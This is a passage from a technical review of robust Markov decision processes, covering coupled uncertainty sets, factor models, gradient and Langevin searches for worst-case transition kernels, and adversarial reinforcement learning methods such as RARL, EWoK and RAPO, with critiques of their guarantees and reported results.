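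A full kernel has S²A probabilities, or ten million with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Wang, Ho and Petrik reduce this number by borrowing the form of the worst case for KL sets, in which nature multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor. In terms of rewards, their kernel is

pᵢ(s,a) proportional to p̄ᵢ(s,a) · exp(−θ·φ(i) / λ(s,a))

The vector φ(i) lists a few features of next state i, such as its stock level, and θ·φ(i) stands in for that state's value. A smaller λ(s,a) lets nature distort the nominal probabilities more. With 20 features, the kernel has 20 + SA = 10,020 parameters. Nature's budget now limits how far these parameters may move from their estimates.

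The gradient can be written as an average over transitions, so an algorithm can estimate it from simulated transitions. The 2024 paper does this and adds a transition kernel for continuous states, which it builds from a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

Sharing θ across all states weakens the guarantee, because the resulting set of kernels is generally not rectangular and the proof for the inner loop no longer applies. In an inventory problem, the double loop with this kernel found policies with much better worst-case performance than an ordinary policy gradient did, but the worst case in that test was the one found within the parameterised set.

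### When uncertainty ties the states together

A small example shows what goes wrong without rectangularity. A shipment travels by river and then by road, and earns a reward of 1 if it arrives. In wetter seasons the river is easier to navigate but the road is worse. The river leg succeeds with probability θ and the road leg with probability 1 − θ, where θ is between 0.2 and 0.9. Without discounting, the expected return is θ(1 − θ).

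| Method | θ for the river | θ for the road | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| State-by-state updates | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Gradient descent from θ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

State-by-state updates choose the worst case separately for each state, so they can combine a dry season for the river with a wet one for the road. They solve the problem for the rectangular hull, the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original uncertainty set, so their estimate of the worst case is safe but too pessimistic.

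Gradient descent keeps a single θ but can stop at a value that isn't the worst case. As θ rises, the return changes at a rate of 1 − θ through the river leg and −θ through the road leg, because the shipment reaches the road only with probability θ. The visit probabilities now affect the direction of the search as well as its speed. Below θ = 0.5, the total rate, 1 − 2θ, is positive, so nature lowers θ until it reaches 0.2. No small change from there would lower the return further, but a jump to 0.9 would. A search that started at exactly 0.5 wouldn't move, although that value is the best case for the decision maker.

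The gradient result of 0.16 is also wrong in the more dangerous direction, because it makes the policy look safer than it is. The true value lies between 0.16 and the rectangular hull's lower bound of 0.02.

Ignoring the coupling between states can produce worse policies. Li and colleagues cite a machine replacement experiment by Wiesemann and coauthors in which policies computed for the s-rectangular hull had costs up to 30% higher than a policy that approximately respected the coupling, and those computed for the (s,a)-rectangular hull had costs up to 60% higher. Coupled sets also arise naturally from data, since the smallest confidence regions for a kernel estimated from a large sample are typically ellipsoids that link the states.

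The Hamiltonian cycle proof showed that evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general coupled sets, so we can either restrict the form of the coupling or accept approximate answers and long running times.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement take the first route. In their factor model, every transition distribution is a mixture of r shared distributions, w₁ to w_r:

p(s,a) = Σₖ uₖ(s,a) · wₖ

The mixture weights uₖ(s,a) are known and non-negative, and nature picks each factor wₖ from its own set 𝒲ₖ. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the robust update is

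new v(s) = max over a [ r(s,a) + γ Σₖ uₖ(s,a) · (min over wₖ ∈ 𝒲ₖ of wₖ·v) ]

This works even though the states share factors, because the same wₖ is worst for all of them. It is the one that leads to the lowest average value, whatever the factor's weight in each state. In the shipment example, by contrast, the river leg and the road leg have opposite worst-case values of θ.

The update also saves time because each round solves one inner problem per factor instead of one per state-action pair. With 20 factors, 1,000 states and 10 actions, that means 20 inner problems instead of 10,000. Some deterministic policy is always optimal for these factored uncertainty sets, which isn't guaranteed for s-rectangular sets.

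The factors must be independent. Without independence, the problem is as hard as the general one, because any ambiguity set becomes a factor model if each state-action pair has its own factor. An analyst must therefore find a few factors that explain the transitions and can plausibly vary separately. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that policies from the factor model did better than s-rectangular ones both under the nominal kernel and in the worst case. They also mention k-rectangular sets, by Shie Mannor and coauthors, as another form of coupling that algorithms can handle efficiently.

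### Searching general coupled sets

Li and colleagues take the second approach with two algorithms for evaluating a fixed policy. Both describe the transition kernel with q parameters that range over a convex set.

**Frank-Wolfe**, the method from the timing comparison, stops after at most 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) steps, regardless of the number of parameters, but it may stop at a local minimum. The possible error depends on how far the set is from rectangular. At the stopping point, the algorithm can compare the lowest value of the linear approximation over the true set with its lowest value over the rectangular hull. For the shipment at θ = 0.2, the difference is 0.14, while the actual error is 0.07. In general, the error bound multiplies this difference by a factor that reflects how much the visits can vary between kernels, and it assumes that the policy can eventually reach every state from every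 other.

**Projected Langevin dynamics** adds random noise to each gradient step before projecting back onto the set. For the shipment, enough noise would eventually carry θ from 0.2 past the peak at 0.5, after which the gradient would lead it to 0.9. If the noise is small compared with the gradient, the search spends most of its time near the true worst case in the long run. Li and colleagues prove that the expected error can be as small as the user wants for any convex parameter set. But the number of gradient steps used in their proof grows exponentially with a power of q, and faster than ε⁻⁴ as ε shrinks.

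They compared the methods on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, using an ellipsoidal set with 2,400 parameters. For smaller sets, the noisy search found kernels that were worse for the policy than those Frank-Wolfe found, which suggests that Frank-Wolfe had stopped at local minima. For larger sets, the two methods' results agreed. The noisy search was also faster, taking 310 to 429 seconds, compared with 499 to 1,950 for Frank-Wolfe. But the noisy search ran for only 100 steps, far fewer than its guarantee requires, and there was no exact answer to compare it with, so even the better result may miss the worst case.

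Li and colleagues find a policy by alternating one of these searches with a small policy step, much as in the double loop. They object that the earlier convergence proof by Wang, Ho and Petrik implicitly assumes that each policy has finitely many worst-case kernels, and that it doesn't provide an oracle for coupled sets. Their proof needs neither this assumption nor a tolerance that shrinks every round.

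The method still needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ policy steps, not counting the inner search. Ten times the accuracy requires 10,000 times as many policy steps, each with a tolerance 100 times smaller. The total work could grow by a factor of more than 10¹², according to the bound for the noisy search. On a machine replacement problem with 10 states and 5 unknown parameters, the method's policies performed within 0.5% of those from Wiesemann and coauthors' older approximation, so the extra computation made little difference there.

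### Narrowing the shared parameters with data

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses known ties between states to shrink the ambiguity set before solving the problem. In its example, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels. The probability of success at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known coefficients determined by the position, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities.

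The usual approach estimates a separate confidence interval at each position. Schnitzer and colleagues turn every interval into a constraint on θ₁ and θ₂ and keep only the pairs that satisfy all of them. Suppose that data give these intervals:

| Position | Success probability | Interval from its own data | Interval from all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | θ₁ | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
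| B | θ₂ | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.58 to 0.90 |
| C | 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| D | 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ | 0 to 1 (no data) | 0.66 to 0.85 |

The precise estimate at C raises the lower limit at B, and position D gets a useful interval even though the rover has never been there. If the probability that all the original intervals are correct is 95%, the probability that the region for θ₁ and θ₂ contains the true values is at least 95%.

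Finding the best policy for this region is again NP-hard in general, because the positions share parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the region with a series of larger rectangular sets, some tighter and some faster to solve. Each set contains the original region, so the computed return never exceeds what the policy guarantees, whereas the result of an unfinished gradient search can. On established benchmarks, they report substantially tighter estimates than separate intervals give.

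The improvement comes from narrower ranges at each state. Once the set is rectangular, nature can again choose different parameter values in different states. For the shipment, if the data still allow every θ from 0.2 to 0.9, this approach gives 0.02, the same as state-by-state updates.

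## Can a trained adversary find the worst case in large simulators?

A trained adversary can find dynamics that are bad for a policy, but this doesn't prove that no worse dynamics exist. It is useful because it works on problems too large for the methods in the earlier sections. For example, in a common simulation of a two-legged walker, the controller receives 24 numbers that describe the body and sends back 6 motor commands. These numbers vary continuously, so no table can hold the transition probabilities, and the inner problem would have infinitely many unknowns.

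Instead, an engineer has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns one next state. Two neural networks replace the tables. A policy network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates the value of each state. Both learn from simulated transitions, which an adversary interferes with during training so that the policy learns to cope with bad dynamics.

### What the adversary controls

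Adversaries differ mainly in which part of the simulation they can change. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work similarly.

| The adversary controls | Set it searches | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | next states that an allowed force can produce, at every step | a second policy to train |
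| Physical parameters, such as mass or friction | one simulator for each parameter setting | runs in many simulators |
| Probabilities of next states | distributions close to the nominal one | several simulated next states per step |
| The controller's actions | next states that a corrupted action can produce | a second policy to train |
| The controller's observations | none, because the dynamics stay the same | a second policy to train |

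The last kind lies outside the robust MDP as defined here, although its training loop is similar.

**Forces.** In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and coauthors introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second policy disturbs the simulated system. The two policies learn in turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the controller to raise its return despite the disturbances.
2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary, whose reward is the controller's with the sign reversed.
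3. Repeat.

The second step uses gradients to search for bad dynamics, as in the previous section, but the adversary has to estimate its gradient from simulated runs. If the force depends only on the current state, the possible kernels form an s-rectangular set, because the choice of force in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the agent and the adversary in turn, each with its own runs against a fixed opponent. Nakanishi and colleagues say that this alternation doubles the number of simulated steps. They describe RARL's policies as robust in practice but without theoretical guarantees.

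**Physical parameters.** In 2016, Aravind Rajeswaran and coauthors proposed EPOpt, which runs the policy in simulators with many parameter settings and trains it only on the worst-performing fraction of runs. If that fraction is a tenth, training discards nine out of ten runs. This in effect lets an adversary raise the probability of any setting to as much as ten times its original value. Domain randomisation, a common alternative, has no adversary and trains the policy equally on all the randomly drawn settings.

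A parameter adversary searches far fewer dimensions than a force adversary, but its uncertainty set is usually not rectangular. A robot's mass, for example, stays the same throughout a run, so its value affects the transitions in every state. The search can therefore stop at a local minimum, as gradient descent did in the shipment example. An engineer can avoid this by trying a grid of values if there are only one or two parameters, but the grid becomes too large when there are many.

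### Resampling the simulator's next states

A third approach needs no second policy. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, use the exponential reweighting for KL sets to turn an ordinary simulator into an approximate worst-case one. Their method, EWoK (short for "estimate the worst kernel"), first appeared in 2023. At each step it does the following:

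1. Simulate N possible next states from the current state and action.
2. Estimate the value v of each one with the critic.
3. Choose one of them with probability proportional to exp(−αv), and continue the run from there.
4. Store the transition and train the policy and critic with any standard algorithm.

The nominal probabilities don't appear in the third step because the simulator has already applied them. Likely states turn up more often among the N draws. (The published formula also subtracts the average value of the draws, but this has no effect, since it multiplies every weight by the same factor.)

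The four-state example shows how the number of draws matters. With α = 1, the exact reweighted distribution has an average of 1.87, compared with the nominal 2.6. Treating z as the value of each next state, resampling gives the following averages:

| Draws N | Average z of the chosen state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.95 |
| no limit | 1.87 |

With one draw, the adversary has nothing to choose between, so the simulator stays nominal. If there are only a few draws, the adversary is still weaker than its α suggests, and the policy trains under dynamics that are too mild.

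### When is resampling justified?

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and (s,a)-rectangular KL sets, the estimated transition kernel converges to the worst-case kernel. Their procedure runs policy iteration on the adversary's side and solves the inner problem by reweighting. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The proof assumes exact values and a separate α for each state and action, chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget. The practical version uses an approximate critic and the same α everywhere. If the gaps between next-state values were a tenth as large as in the example, the same α would produce a KL divergence of about 0.004 instead of 0.344. At convergence, the kernel is still the worst case for some set of KL budgets, but these budgets differ from state to state and the engineer doesn't choose them.

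The proof also doesn't account for the policy changing during training. But resampling avoids one cause of the cycling described in the section on policy iteration, because EWoK resamples the outcome of every action the policy tries, including exploratory actions it doesn't currently prefer.

A more basic limitation is that KL sets exclude outcomes missing from the nominal model. Many physics simulators are deterministic, so all N draws would be identical, and a KL set around a deterministic kernel contains only that kernel. Wang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the simulated states or actions.

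The noise then limits what the adversary can do. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of κ lets the adversary shift the average outcome by at most σ√(2κ). In their cart-pole experiment, σ is 0.01 for the cart's position, so even a budget of 0.4 allows a shift of only about 0.009 per step. Such shifts can add up, but they can't reproduce the motion of a pole several times longer than the one in the simulator.

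### How EWoK performed

The experiments nevertheless included changes of that kind. Wang and colleagues trained controllers on cart-pole and on three walker tasks (standing, walking and running), using two standard learning algorithms for each domain. They sampled 15 next states per step for cart-pole and 10 for the walker. They trained the controllers in one fixed simulator, then tested them with different noise and physical parameters, such as pole length, gravity and the damping of the walker's joints.

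On cart-pole, EWoK's controllers performed better than ordinary ones when the dynamics moved away from their nominal values. They also performed better than domain randomisation, even though that method used a separate controller for each physical parameter and varied the parameter during training. On the walker, EWoK generally lost less performance than the ordinary algorithms. The results are plotted as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

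The extra draws took little time because the simulators are fast. A training run on the walker tasks went from about five hours to six with one algorithm, and from six to seven with the other. In a slow simulator, the extra draws would add much more time. The method also needs to simulate several outcomes from exactly the same state, which is impossible on a physical robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the dynamics could supply the draws instead.

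These tests show that resampling helps under some realistic changes, but not that it finds the worst kernel, because the altered poles and joints lie outside the KL set covered by the method's proof.

### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines exponential reweighting with a group of simulators. Its method, RAPO, has two adversaries, each with its own KL budget. One reweights the next states for each state and action, and the other reweights the simulators.

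The first adversary doesn't choose a distribution directly. It uses the dual of the inner problem for KL sets, which has a single unknown, α:

worst-case value = maximum over α of [ −(1/α) log E exp(−αv) − κ/α ]

Here E is the average over next states drawn from the nominal model, and κ is the KL budget. (Kim and Sreenath write η for α and ε for the budget.) As with the linear program's dual, every α gives a valid lower bound. In the four-state example with a budget of 0.344, the bound is 1.71 at α = 0.5, 1.87 at α = 1 and 1.74 at α = 2. The bound at α = 1 equals the true worst case.

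The best α differs between states and actions, and searching for it every time would be slow. RAPO therefore trains a small network, AdvNet, to predict α from the state and, optionally, the action. For example, if strong torques on a simulated pendulum of uncertain mass tend to fail when the pendulum is heavy, AdvNet could learn to predict a larger α for those actions.

Small errors in predicting α do little harm. Kim and Sreenath prove that the loss in the dual value grows only with the square of the error, provided α stays above some minimum. In the example, using 0.9 instead of 1 lowers the bound by about 0.003. Unlike a poorly trained adversary in RARL, a poor prediction in RAPO can't make the policy look safer than it is, because an error in either direction makes the bound more pessimistic.

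RAPO's simulators are deterministic, so the method gets varied outcomes by building K copies of the simulator with different physical parameters. It treats a random choice among these copies as the nominal model.

The second adversary gives more weight to the copies that are worst for the current policy. It takes a sample of recorded states and actions, simulates one step from each in every copy, and scores each copy by the critic's average value for the resulting states. Each copy's new weight is proportional to its original weight times exp(−β × score). The adversary uses bisection to find the β at which the weights reach their KL budget.

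A full round of training has five steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded state and action, draw m next states from the weighted copies.
3. Use the critic, AdvNet and the dual formula to compute a pessimistic target for the value.
4. Update the critic and the policy towards these targets with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and update AdvNet.
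5. Score the copies again and adjust their weights.

The recorded runs use the nominal simulator throughout, and the adversaries affect only the targets. EWoK moves the system into the bad states, so its policy gets more practice than RAPO's in states that the nominal dynamics might rarely reach.

### Gaps between RAPO's theory and its algorithm

The dual value is a maximum over α, but AdvNet is trained to lower the target. If the target included the term −κ/α, training would drive α towards zero, where the term falls without limit. The detailed pseudocode in the appendix omits the term. Training then raises α until a penalty for exceeding the budget stops it, which is more sensible, but the target is too high by κ/α. In the four-state example, the target would be 2.21 instead of 1.87, so it would no longer be a lower bound.

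The pseudocode also adjusts each predicted α by bisection before using it, so AdvNet doesn't remove the search altogether.

Sampling weakens the lower bound too. Kim and Sreenath point out that estimating the average from m draws biases the result upward, and they suggest subtracting a correction. In the four-state example, the bias is about 0.03 with 16 draws, for a result of 1.89. The bias is larger when the damaging states are rare, because most sets of draws then miss them.

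Their claim that the dual fixes the blind spots of methods that test only a limited set of simulators is too strong for a finite group. K deterministic copies produce at most K different next states for any state and action, and a KL adversary can only reweight those. If a mass between two of the sampled values is especially harmful, RAPO can miss it just as a direct search over the same copies would. Kim and Sreenath prove that the error falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

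The scores have a similar weakness. They depend on one simulated step and on a single critic shared by all the copies, so a change in mass or friction that does its damage gradually could receive too little weight.

### RAPO's results

The clearest numbers come from a simulated drone that must move a load, hung from a cable, along a looping path. During training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The harder test used a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 m and disturbances drawn from a range twice as large. The table gives the average distance between the load and its intended path, in centimetres.

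| Method | Crashes, harder conditions | Error, harder conditions | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's error in the harder test is about a third lower than the next-best method's, and it loses almost no accuracy in the training conditions. The errors cover only flights that didn't crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they are.

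The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath say the rates come from 20 episodes, but each episode would then count for 5%, so rates of 12% and 16% are impossible. If RAPO did complete 20 flights without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 flights in a row would be crash-free about one time in twenty.

Another experiment compared the methods on four simulated walking and running bodies, varying mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 50% to 150% of their nominal values in steps of 10%. RAPO stayed close to PPO near the nominal values and lost less performance further away. The results are again reported only as curves, with five training runs per setting. Raising friction above its nominal value made no difference to any method, so that half of the friction test is little help in comparing their robustness.

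Testing each parameter separately requires 44 settings, while testing every combination would take 14,641. A heavy body with weak motors may be much worse than either change alone, so the worst combination would remain unknown even if all the single-parameter curves were flat.

Removing either adversary made RAPO less robust, and removing both reduced robustness the most. The version without AdvNet performed worse than full RAPO even though it searches for α directly, which should be more accurate than predicting it with a trained network. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to stopping the search after a limited number of iterations. But each bisection step halves the error, so a few iterations should be enough. AdvNet may help for some reason other than estimating the worst case more accurately.

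Every run in the tests of K and m finished within 45 minutes, so the method isn't especially slow at this scale. Performance improved up to about 16 copies and then levelled off on three of the four bodies. This helps in choosing K, but it doesn't mean that 16 copies cover the ambiguity set.

### Why a low return is not a guarantee

Suppose an adversary reduces a policy's return from 100 to 60. If the adversary's dynamics belong to the ambiguity set and the measured return is accurate, the worst-case return is at most 60, but it could be 20. The adversary gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, as a feasible distribution does in the linear program, so it can't provide a guarantee, which requires a lower bound.

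RAPO's dual formula can give a lower bound on a single update, but not on the whole return. To guarantee a lower bound on the return, an estimated value function must lie at or below its own worst-case update in every state. A learned critic doesn't guarantee this, because it is trained on a sample of states and makes errors even in those. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in each update can grow to an error of 10 in the value.

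Kim and Sreenath bound the difference between the states visited under RAPO's dynamics and those visited in the true worst case. Three of the bound's five terms shrink with more simulators, more samples and better predictions of α. The other two grow with the square roots of the KL budgets, and more computation doesn't reduce them. Their bound on the gap between the nominal and worst-case values also grows with the square root of the budget. The theory therefore doesn't establish that RAPO's adversary is any closer to the worst case than the nominal simulator is.

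A weak adversary can make a policy look more robust than it is, as research on observation attacks shows. In 2020, Huan Zhang and coauthors proposed defences that made a policy's actions change little when its observations changed slightly, but they had no practical way to build an adversary that planned for long-term damage. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, the defences later proved inadequate against stronger attacks. In 2021, Zhang and coauthors trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. The dynamics didn't change in that work, but a weak force or parameter adversary can mislead in the same way. An engineer can guard against this by freezing the finished policy and training several new adversaries against it from different starting points. The lowest return found is still only an upper bound on the worst-case return, though a tighter one.

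**Unstable training.** Alternating between training a policy and training an adversary can cycle instead of converging, as the two-action example showed. Kim and Sreenath found RARL unstable on the simulated walker, and in the drone test its policies crashed about twice as often as those trained with domain randomisation. RARL was a rival to their own method, so it might have done better with more careful tuning.

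In 2020, Eugene Vinitsky and coauthors proposed training against a population of adversaries, so that a policy can't succeed just by adapting to one adversary's behavior. But a population gives no lower bound either, since all its members may miss the same weakness. Kim and Sreenath still list this approach among those that lack stability and a clear limit on how far the dynamics may change.

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid alternating between training the policy and training the adversary for observation attacks. The adversary's value is the policy's value with the sign reversed, so they derive the adversary from the existing critic instead of training it in separate runs. EWoK uses its critic in much the same way for transitions.

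An adversary can also be too strong for the real problem. Wang and colleagues found that raising α generally helped the walker under altered dynamics, but they warn that raising it too far can make a policy too conservative. On the running task, EWoK earned less reward than the ordinary algorithm under the nominal dynamics.

In *ADARL*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) report larger losses for RNAC, a 2023 method that estimates worst-case values from several sampled next states. They compared it with their own method, which limits the policy network's complexity and has no adversary. They trained both methods under varying dynamics and tested them under the nominal dynamics.

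| Simulated body | RNAC | AdaRL (no adversary) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,542 | 2,110 |
| Walker | 1,907 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 1,022 | 3,067 |
| Humanoid | 2,351 | 5,429 |

Li and colleagues attribute the lost return to the caution of worst-case training and the errors it causes in large problems. The comparison favours their method, because a robust policy deliberately gives up some nominal performance. Still, a loss of half or more of the return on three of the four bodies is large.

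Some of this caution comes from the ambiguity set, not the search. If the set is rectangular and lets the load's mass change during a flight, even a perfect search underestimates the real system's worst-case return. A weak search raises the estimate, and which error is larger can't be determined from a single measured return.

### Comparing the adversary with an exact solution

The methods from the earlier sections can compute the true worst case for a problem small enough to store in a table. Comparing the adversary's result with that worst case shows how much the adversary missed. Kim and Sreenath report no such comparison for RAPO.

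Wang and colleagues come close to testing this with EWoK, although it resamples next states and has no trained adversary. They use a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Under the nominal dynamics, an agent walking beside the cliff has a 4% chance of slipping over the edge. Their KL budget of 0.4 allows this chance to rise to about 31%. The best policy for the nominal dynamics walks along the edge, while the best policy for the adverse dynamics keeps away from it. With five draws per step, EWoK learned a policy that closely resembles the one for the adverse dynamics.

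The reference solution may not be the true worst case. Wang and colleagues built it by making slips towards the cliff as likely as the budget allowed, instead of minimising the expected value at each state. In the standard layout, the goal is at the end of the row that contains the cliff, so from a distant row a slip towards the cliff also brings the agent closer to the goal, and a slip the other way would be worse for it. Wang and colleagues also compare the solutions only as coloured maps with arrows for the actions, so their test does not measure numerically how far EWoK's values are from the exact ones.
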